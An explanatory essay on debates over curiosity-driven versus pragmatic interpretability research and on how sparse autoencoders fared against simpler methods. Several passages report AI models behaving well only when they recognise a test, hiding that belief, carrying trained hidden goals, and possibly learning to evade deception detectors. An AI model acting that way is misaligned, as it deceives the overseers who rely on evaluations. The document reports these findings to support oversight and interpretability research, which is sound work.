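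Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that planning fails because nobody at the centre can know in advance which problems will become solvable. He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for a gap that has just become possible to fill. Practical benefits are even harder to foresee, because they depend on an unpredictable discovery and then on somebody finding a use for it. Polanyi recalled a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked about the possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, six months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

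Unlike most stories of this kind, Polanyi's includes a forecast by well-informed people, and the forecast was wrong. It is still a messy example, because thousands of people were already working on the bomb in secret, and their work had grown mainly out of experiments on uranium.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) makes the same case for interpretability. Bau was responding at a NeurIPS workshop to Nanda's argument for pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems for their practical importance and checking progress on objective tasks. He compared this approach to glassmaking in Murano, Venice, around 1600, where artisans had learned to grind fine glass into spectacle lenses. Bau is grateful to them because he would be nearly blind without glasses.

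In October 1608 the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of the invention in June 1609, built his own within days and soon raised the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate that the instrument could identify ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no obvious practical use, and found craters on the Moon and four moons circling Jupiter.

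Bau thinks interpretability researchers are in a similar position. Until recently humans were the only clear example of rational thought, and now there is a second one that people can take apart and inspect. The nature of thinking, belief and meaning used to be a question for philosophy, and Bau thinks researchers can now make it a scientific one. He says they should pursue it even without a practical reason, but he doesn't want curiosity to take over the field. He describes three aims for his own lab and considers helping people learn from AI the most important. The other two are catching models that deceive and pursuing these scientific questions.

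A reader called Davi liked the essay but objected to its picture of Galileo as idly curious. Davi wrote that Galileo had been wrestling with the great scientific questions of his time for years and turned his telescope to the sky hoping to settle them. Bau agreed. He added a passage about Copernicus, who had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth goes round the Sun, and said he didn't mean to recommend "idle random musings". Another reader, Dan, thought people get curious when a clear answer comes within reach, as it did for questions about Jupiter once there was a telescope.

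Davi's correction changes the advice. Galileo used an observation to test a theory on which many other beliefs depended, which is close to what Jeffares and van der Schaar want people to do with grokking and double descent. The remaining disagreement is over whether the theory has to matter in practice. Galileo's detour was also cheap, since he already had the telescope and the Senate was paying him for it. (The moons of Jupiter did turn out to have a use. Galileo proposed them as a clock for finding longitude, and by the end of the century surveyors had used them to correct the map of France.)

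Interpretability has a smaller example, and it comes from the pragmatic side. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's team, describes a project that Christina Lu led with Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. It began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two with no clear goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to the Assistant. Only then could they test whether holding a model at the high end of this direction would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules, without making it less capable. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with a task like that.

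The same team gives the best reply to the argument from unplanned discovery. It agrees that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and that some of the field should work that way, though its members disagree about how much. Its argument is about how the next researcher should choose to work. People drawn to interpretability tend to enjoy curiosity-driven work, so the team expects the field to have too much of it already. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then deciding deliberately whether to continue. It thinks Lindsey's group could safely ignore this advice because it had early access to new models and unusually good judgement about which leads to follow.

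Both sides want some of each kind of work but disagree about the proportions, and neither has good numbers for them. The DeepMind team says it can't easily tell whether too many researchers are trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

### Whether asking for a plan does harm

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, made a stronger objection in a comment on the DeepMind post. The post asks researchers for a theory of change, which is an account of how their work will lead to the outcome they want. Ngo thinks people are steered away from important science by this kind of reasoning, and by talk of comparative advantage and of work being useful in ten years. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, and considering only plans they expected to work within a decade.

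Polanyi complained that people forecast badly. Ngo adds that the need to forecast also affects which problems people choose, because someone who must describe a route to impact will look for a problem with an obvious one. In the earlier example of a funder choosing among 1,000 proposals, the forecast often missed the one enormously valuable project, but if Ngo is right, nobody would have proposed that project at all.

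Potts has a similar worry. Getting computers to write text was a niche topic for much of his career and now practically defines AI, and reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest subject in the field in 2022. Having watched this happen, he is reluctant to dismiss whole areas because he could do damage by steering people away from them.

A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* made the same argument using the example of electricity, whose applications nobody could have described before knowing what it was. But the commenter also agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability. These views are compatible, because a field may have too many researchers even if nobody can foresee its value.

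Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from modest steps, so anyone who thinks modest steps can succeed should lean towards them. He named several that he thought could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring the reasoning that models write down. He admitted that people might not know in advance whether such measures would be enough.

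Ngo then clarified that he had conflated work whose main effect is to persuade politicians with engineering-type attempts to make models safer. He doubted both and wanted more science-type work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and which people could know in advance would succeed. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

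Their disagreement becomes clearer in an argument Shah made later in the thread. He expects the chance of success in a complex situation to follow an S-shaped curve. In the simplest such curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where p is the chance that things go well and x adds up everything that helps. If p is 50%, raising x by 0.1 brings it to 52.5%. If p is 1%, the same effort brings it to only 1.1%. Modest steps therefore do the most good when the outcome is in the balance. Ngo puts the chance of disaster below 50%, so Shah found it odd that he expected so little from engineering.

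Shah allowed for exceptions, including the possibility that people can barely tell which steps are improvements. Ngo's view is similar. He said he was confused about whether much safety work, including evaluations of dangerous abilities, does good, does harm or has no net effect. He thinks work can be relied on to help only if it aims at something principled. The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers can tell if a modest step is an improvement, and the examples of Newton and Darwin offer little evidence about that. Many of their contemporaries were equally curious and are now forgotten.

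Another commenter accepted Ngo's claim about how science works but asked whether curiosity had also got humanity "into its current mess". People built AI largely because they were curious about it, and some of them now fear the result. The commenter thought some of their own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good. Ngo answered that the first generations of AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that deep learning researchers put this aside in favour of scores that were easier to measure. He admitted it is easy to fit history to a theory afterwards.

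Engineers adopted SwiGLU for its scores when nobody could explain them, which fits Ngo's account. Hyperparameter transfer doesn't fit, because it came out of theory. It also makes large models cheaper to build, and anyone who thinks larger models are dangerous has to count that against the theory. Curiosity can still be a way to make discoveries, but this objection weakens the idea that people who follow their curiosity needn't consider the consequences.

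### Knowledge that outlasts current models

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives a more practical reason for wanting deep understanding. His personal post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published a few days after DeepMind's, defends ambitious interpretability, the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work.

Gao's main comparison is between mechanistic understanding and a software debugger. Without a debugger, a programmer can print a few values, run the program, guess what went wrong and try again, but each run gives only a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at everything inside it, which often exposes several false assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations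 predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming, or behaving well so it can pursue hidden aims later, may look exactly like an honest one.

The argument also concerns future systems, which Gao expects to look very different from current models. Gao thinks many current safety methods are like changing a program's settings more or less at random until it works again. People who do this don't know why the program works, so they can't tell which change will break it. Gao thinks people who know why a method works can at least expect some warning before it fails.

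The history of hyperparameter transfer offers some support. Kosson and colleagues' account of the role of weight decay gives engineers some idea of which changes to the training recipe might cause trouble. But engineers had already made much progress with a less accurate explanation, and had found the right adjustment by trial and error.

The first commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, and considered several weaker versions of the goal. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about a model, the model contains far too much detail for a person to hold. A weaker version requires only that the person could answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it, which again means knowing everything. A still weaker version accepts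 answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this version, but it is difficult in practice because when researchers remove one component to see what it does, others may compensate for the loss (this is called self-repair), and some components push against the model's final answer. The commenter added that pursuing this last version is hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability.

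This is a good argument against full understanding as a literal goal. It is weaker against Gao's reasons for pursuing that goal, because a debugger is useful to people who will never read the whole program. The commenter liked most of the research Gao was defending and thought much of it more likely than the alternatives to carry over to very different systems. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible and calls it a big bet with a big payoff. As evidence of progress, Gao reports circuits (sets of connected parts that produce a behaviour) simple enough to understand with a day's work. They come from small models that researchers trained to be easy to interpret, so they don't yet show that anyone can do the same for an ordinarily trained model.

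Another commenter gave a reason to expect simpler methods to reach a limit. Many of these methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then try to suppress it. If developers train a model until a deception detector stops going off, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses. The commenter hoped that people who understood what had gone wrong could correct the cause. On this view, a research programme is "promising" if it could produce results after ten years of work with a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now.

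The DeepMind team had already answered the point about future systems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. If they don't, it is hard to predict which research will still apply, and the team thinks much existing mechanistic interpretability work will apply poorly. It suggests concentrating on topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different model designs, such as superposition, in which networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

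Both sides can check that suggestion by testing an explanation from one kind of network on another kind that exists today. Researchers who expect their knowledge to last could say in advance which parts of the explanation should still hold. A full account of one model might do worse on this test than a rough account of what many models have in common.

### Alchemy and steam engines

Theorists can also argue from the history of technology, since people have often built machines before understanding how they worked. In December 2017, two researchers drew opposite lessons from this history. In a speech accepting a NeurIPS prize for his and Benjamin Recht's paper on random features, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy.

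Rahimi granted that alchemy often worked. Alchemists contributed to metallurgy, dyes and glassmaking, but they also believed they could turn lead into gold. He thought methods of this kind were acceptable for sharing photographs, but not for health care or anything that shapes public debate. He told of a network that stopped learning after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. Another of his examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. People said it worked by reducing the drift in each layer's inputs, but Rahimi complained that nobody had shown this. The next year, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues deliberately put drift back into networks that used the technique. The networks still trained well, which is strong evidence against the standard explanation.

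Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied online that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers had nearly always been ahead of theorists, since the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. LeCun thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because a similar one had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, in favour of methods with better mathematical guarantees.

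LeCun also valued understanding, and Rahimi was asking mainly for simple experiments and theorems. They disagreed about what people should do while waiting for a theory. Rahimi's concern was at least as practical as LeCun's, since he wanted explanations so that people could rely on the systems.

LeCun's examples show that theory often comes second, but not that it is worth the wait. Thermodynamics makes a better case for that. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked how much work anyone could get from a given amount of heat, and the theory that grew out of his answer puts the limit at

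1 − T_cold/T_hot

where the temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 450 and 300 kelvin can turn at most a third of its heat into work, however well its builders make it. So engineers knew when to stop improving a design and start looking for a hotter boiler. Deep learning theorists have nothing so general to offer yet.

Theory sometimes comes before an invention and sometimes after it. Flexner's story has Maxwell's equations coming before radio, while LeCun's list has radio coming before information theory. Both are right, because radio depended on the first theory and gave rise to the second. People can therefore support either order by choosing their examples.

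### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues use the steam engine and the aeroplane as precedents for learning mechanics, the theory of training they hope to build. They point out that thermodynamics came to explain far more than engines, and that aerodynamics helped people understand bird flight as well as design aircraft. They hope a theory of deep learning will likewise help explain biological intelligence.

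They argue that such a theory is already emerging, and give five lines of evidence. Each has a counterpart in physics:

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases have exact solutions | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Extreme cases are simpler | Infinite width or depth | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws fit the measurements | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws of planetary motion |
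| Researchers can separate the effects of different settings | Rules for changing the learning rate with width | Rescaling a problem to remove its units |
| Different systems behave alike | Similar internal representations in different models | Different materials behaving alike near a phase change |

A tiny deep linear network shows what an exact solution can offer. It has one weight a in its first layer and one weight b in its second, so it multiplies its input by u = ab, and it has to learn to multiply by s. Suppose that the inputs have an average square of 1, that both weights start at the same small positive value and that the training steps are very small. The learning rule then becomes

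du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Early on, u is tiny, so it grows slowly. If s = 1 and u starts at 0.001, the network takes 3.5 units of time to get halfway to its target, and for about two-thirds of that time it has covered less than a tenth of the distance. Then it improves quickly. For a weaker pattern, with s = 0.25, the network takes 11 units to get halfway. A network with only one layer would follow du/dt = s − u and, starting from zero, would get halfway in 0.7 units whatever the value of s. The second layer therefore makes the network learn strong patterns before weak ones, with a long period of little progress before each.

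Sudden improvement after a plateau seems much less mysterious once it appears in a model with two weights, and solving the model lets us predict which patterns will be learned first. Anyone who values this understanding without asking what it is for has accepted a small part of the case for research driven by curiosity.

Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws, and its threshold follows from simple mathematics. Suppose that near a minimum the loss has the shape ½λθ², where λ measures how sharply it curves. Each training step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size, so training should diverge if λ exceeds 2/η. In networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, λ tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. The calculation doesn't explain why λ rises to the threshold and stays near it, and Simon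 and colleagues still list the rise as an open question.

The five lines show that parts of a theory exist, but not that they will fit together. Deep linear networks train in a complicated way but can represent only straight lines. Kernel methods, another family of solvable models, can represent curves but train in a simple way. Real networks train in a complicated way and represent curves, and Simon and colleagues say that nobody has a general solvable model that does both. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as a power of model size, and researchers find the exponent by measuring it. Simon and colleagues propose predicting the exponent beforehand as a decisive test of a good theory. No current theory can do that reliably in realistic settings.

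Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the finished theory. It should start from first principles, make mathematical statements and predict the results of experiments. It should cover training, internal representations and final weights in a single account, and be simple enough to give people an intuition for what happens. It should also be useful, for instance by helping people design datasets and giving safety work a rigorous basis, and be explicit about where it stops working.

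Simon and colleagues expect the theory of deep learning to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the cases they care about. Grokking on modular arithmetic is both small and handcrafted. Although they are the most committed defenders of theory in this debate, their humility about its reach means they would give up such a case more readily than many people who study it.

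They advise newcomers to value understanding over the best benchmark scores, advice that Jeffares and van der Schaar would probably dislike. They think researchers who attach an engineering benefit to a scientific paper usually weaken the science without affecting practice. But they say fundamental science should eventually improve performance, so their advice is about when to ask for a use. It makes sense for an individual paper, since a half-developed theory with a small benchmark gain attached may help neither science nor practice.

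Simon and colleagues also answer people who think such a theory is impossible or not worth having. One objection is that competent researchers have tried for decades without success. They reply that deep learning's successes are recent, that the field now has many more people and much more to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This explains why past failure isn't decisive, but defenders of a failing programme could make the same points for a long time. Trying to predict the scaling exponents is a better safeguard because theorists can clearly fail at it.

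Others object that the systems that theorists understand are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one part can help before there is a theory of the whole, and hyperparameter transfer is a good example. Some people say that only a model's overall behaviour matters. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs something like physics, biology and psychology, with interpretability playing the role of biology and connecting the other two.

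The newest objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues say that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved in the breakthroughs, and that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can follow. The prediction about human experts could soon be outdated, but the point about oversight would hold even if AI made the breakthroughs, because people relying on its explanations would still need to understand them.

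### Which arguments do without a use

Gao states two uses for understanding, which are to learn whether a future model is scheming and whether today's safety methods will work on it. Simon and colleagues make usefulness a requirement. These are arguments for waiting longer for practical benefits, and Jeffares and van der Schaar could accept them without changing their standard, since they already count benefits that arrive in the very long term.

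Ngo also has an aim, reducing the risks from AI, and he judges research by whether it helps. He objects only to requiring researchers to explain, before they start, how a project will serve that aim. His view leaves room for a project with no stated use, but not for one that nobody expects to matter for anything.

The argument from unplanned discovery has two versions. In the one that uses Marconi and the atomic bomb as examples, a project needs no use of its own because enough curious people, working on many projects, will produce some uses. This still justifies research by its usefulness, but by the usefulness of the whole field rather than of each project. If nobody outside a field had used its results after fifty years, supporters of this version would have to call the field a failure.

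Flexner also held that a mathematical truth or a new scientific fact needs no further justification, any more than a poem does. Bau says much the same about the question of what it means to think. Only this version of the case defends research that no one expects ever to be useful, and evidence of useful by-products can neither confirm nor refute it. People who accept it still have to decide how much to spend on such knowledge, as governments do with astronomy, and which questions to fund.

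The choice of argument affects what a researcher has to show. Someone who defends the study of the adding network using Gao's argument needs evidence that its lessons apply to other networks. Using Bau's, they need to connect the study to a question as important as Galileo's, which is easier for research on belief or meaning than for research on addition modulo 113.

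## What happened when sparse autoencoders were tested on practical tasks

Understanding a whole network requires breaking it into parts that make sense separately. From 2023, many interpretability researchers hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would provide such parts. They judged an SAE mostly by how accurately it reproduced a model's activations. Several groups then compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks that people outside interpretability also want done, such as detecting harmful requests, and found that the simpler methods usually performed better.

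### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model's concepts are hard to find by looking at its neurons, the individual units inside its layers, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which the network stores each concept as a direction, or pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap.

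An SAE is meant to recover these directions. It takes an activation x, which is a list of numbers, and computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The list f is much longer than x and contains the strength of each feature. The second line rebuilds the activation from the features, and each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one of them. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

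‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty(f)

The penalty grows with the number of active features or with their total size, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some of the SAEs studied in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) have about 131,000 features, but typically only 10 or 11 are active on any one token.

A toy case shows why it helps if few features are active at once. Suppose each activation vector x has two numbers, and a model stores three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE uses these same directions to encode and decode, with both b's at zero. When only the first concept is present, x is (1, 0). Multiplying x by the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the SAE identifies the right concept and rebuilds x exactly. When the first two concepts occur together, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the products are 0.5,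 0.5 and −1, so each of the two concepts gets only half its proper strength.

SAEs learn features without being told which concepts to find. Researchers then usually have a language model label each feature from the text that activates it most. Many researchers hoped these features would be the model's true concepts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team recalls hoping for a readable description of any activation, which would have made many other problems in the field far easier.

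### Why a better reconstruction was weak evidence

Researchers have no list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so they compared designs by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Newer designs steadily reduced this error. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that the team didn't know how to interpret these improvements. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

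*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, tested SAEs on artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Reconstruction error can therefore be misleading, because an SAE can reconstruct much of an activation from the wrong features.

The missing part of the reconstruction may also matter more than it seems. In July 2024, Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually reduced the model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers tended to report this damage as a modest rise in loss, which hides how large it is. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training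 compute, cutting compute to a tenth raises the loss by only 12%, and cutting it to a hundredth raises it by 26%. Nanda replied that the field didn't know how to evaluate the quality of SAEs, though he guessed they could be useful anyway.

Scores for how easy the features are to describe have a similar weakness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind described an absurd SAE that would score well. Suppose activations have 4,000 numbers and the SAE has 131,000 features, of which 4,000 copy the activation and each of the others responds to one particular pair of adjacent words. This SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly and 97% of its features are easy to describe, but it reveals nothing about the model. Counting the active features would expose the problem, since the 4,000 copying features are always active. Less extreme versions are harder to spot, and some real SAEs do have features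 that are active very often and that nobody can interpret.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, the technique should already make possible something that was hard to do without it. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's refusals.

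The standard way to detect harmful requests is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. A probe can learn an accidental pattern in the training data, such as a difference in formatting. Smith and colleagues expected this to be less likely if the probe used only a few SAE features, each representing a clear concept.

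They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking the model only to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

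The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new data. A probe on the single best SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features could, and it did well on held-out prompts of the same type, but it did distinctly worse on the new data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the full reconstruction, it did almost as well as the ordinary probe on familiar data but scored 0.048 lower on the new data. They couldn't tell how much of this was due to poor SAEs. Perhaps harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't have worked well. Either way, someone who just needs a detector can use the linear probe.

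The baseline in that test had an almost perfect score, which left SAEs little room to improve on it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper, gave SAEs a better chance by making detection harder, with small datasets, wrong labels, rare concepts and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that they had wanted SAEs to win, and that they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

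### Removing knowledge and steering

SAEs might still be useful for changing a model, since their features can be suppressed individually. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. Setting the relevant features to zero didn't work, so they used negative values instead. Changing a single feature could make a model forget the answers to some questions with little other damage. But removing several topics required changing several features at once, and the side effects were then at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. *Don't Forget It!* (2025) reports better results from changing features only when certain conditions are met.

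A fair comparison is difficult because the baseline unlearning methods may not remove the knowledge they seem to remove. In late 2026, Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

The largest comparison of steering methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Christopher Potts, a co-author, later wrote the defence of interpretability against its critics. *AxBench* used 500 concepts for each of four test settings (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models). The concepts came from existing labels for SAE features, and a language model wrote the training and test examples for each one.

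To test steering, they asked the model to follow ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. Another language model gave every response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A model that writes about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets nothing.

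| Method | Detecting a concept (0–1) | Steering towards it (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

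LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

The detection scores are less informative than they look, because counting words did nearly as well as the best methods. Still, bad labels seem to have been a large part of the problem, since the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Linear probes were also excellent at detection and nearly useless for steering, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be the wrong one for steering.

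Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much this mattered by relabelling the features with people's tags on Stack Exchange posts. They kept only the best matches and chose a steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, SAEs then came close to the LoRA score, though prompting still did better. However, the LoRA score came from the original benchmark, where the concepts were probably harder. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, so LoRA might have too. The experiment shows that the original test underrated SAEs, but people who know what they want still have no reason to switch from prompting.

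Labels can also be accurate and still mislead. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to represent the colour green and are active when someone asks the model what colour grass is. Suppressing the first changes the model's answer to "red", and suppressing the second does nothing. The second feature turned out to concern the codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the answer when the researchers asked for the code for green. The researchers then gave a language model ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw the text that most activated each feature. That text is the usual evidence for a label, so the usual evidence is very little help in working out what a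 feature does. Adding information about which later features each one influences, and which words it promotes, improved the score to 0.355.

### What SAEs helped people discover

In the tests so far, the researchers already knew which concept to look for, so they couldn't benefit from the main advantage of an SAE, which is finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

Smith and colleagues saw this advantage while preparing their own test. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they found that the harmless set contained questions while the harmful set contained only instructions. A linear probe would probably have learned this difference without anyone noticing. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probes, so the published scores somewhat understate the SAEs' contribution.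 However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar dataset flaws by simpler means, such as looking at the text that most strongly activates an ordinary probe.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives more interesting examples. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and SAEs helped colleagues who didn't know the goal work it out. But searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline, so the success is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular. In other work, researchers used SAEs to discover that language models have internal representations of whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. This entity recognition is useful to anyone studying why models make things up, and it is hard to see how someone would have built a labelled dataset to find it before suspecting it existed.

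SAEs have also outperformed other methods in a few direct comparisons. One group used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. This damaged the model's other abilities less than rival methods did. Smith and colleagues considered this a somewhat niche case, since a regular expression is the type of simple concept an SAE finds easily. They thought convincing wins should have been much easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

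### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluation

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the measured rate had dropped to 0%. This was partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it thought it was in one. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to obtain a direction that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

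*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats this as an important success for work on model internals but a disappointing result for SAEs. Researchers had hoped that SAEs would provide cleaner directions than simple methods could. Yet with an urgent problem and well-developed SAE tools, the SAE features did no better than the vector from one pair of prompts. The case also shows that AxBench is a limited guide. Prompting won easily on that benchmark, but it is hard to write an instruction about tests that makes a model stop treating its situation as a test.

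The 8% doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method they tried, so some of the bad behaviour could be a side effect of steering. Another reason for caution comes from *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, in which Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. If each direction stood for one concept, changing the strength should only give more or less of that concept. The result counts against this assumption, which underlies both SAEs and simple steering, and Hewitt advises researchers to rely on strong tests of what works. The Sonnet result was still valuable, because a score of 0% would have been a poor basis for trusting the model.

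### SAEs and their successors in 2026

Researchers kept using SAEs after these results. In the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der and colleagues describe how people at the company start with a conversation in which a model did something worrying, look for features that were active, and use those features to monitor other conversations or trace what influenced the behaviour. This investigative use is close to the role that Smith and colleagues had recommended for SAEs.

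Looking through SAE features is tedious. If 50 features are active on each token, a reply of 500 tokens has 25,000 feature activations, many of which concern punctuation or grammar. Der and colleagues tried averaging the model's activations over the whole reply before training the SAE, which leaves only 50 active features per reply. In one example, a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged features as the better description of the reply 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for identifying a reply among ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging loses the exact wording.

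*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the sparse autoencoder's list of features with written descriptions. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

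This method also trains on reconstruction, and its training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A fluent sentence may be more persuasive than a list of features even when it is just as wrong. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, and their first paper included a practical test in which AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the new tool beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data, whereas the good baseline in the earlier hidden-goal exercise worked by searching training data. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers, had previously worked on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

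### Back to individual neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned the original reason for building SAEs, arguing that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it, and blames much of the mess in that network on flaws in its design and weak tools for examining it. In a better-designed network of the same size, trained on the same data, at least 99% of last-layer neurons were easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original.

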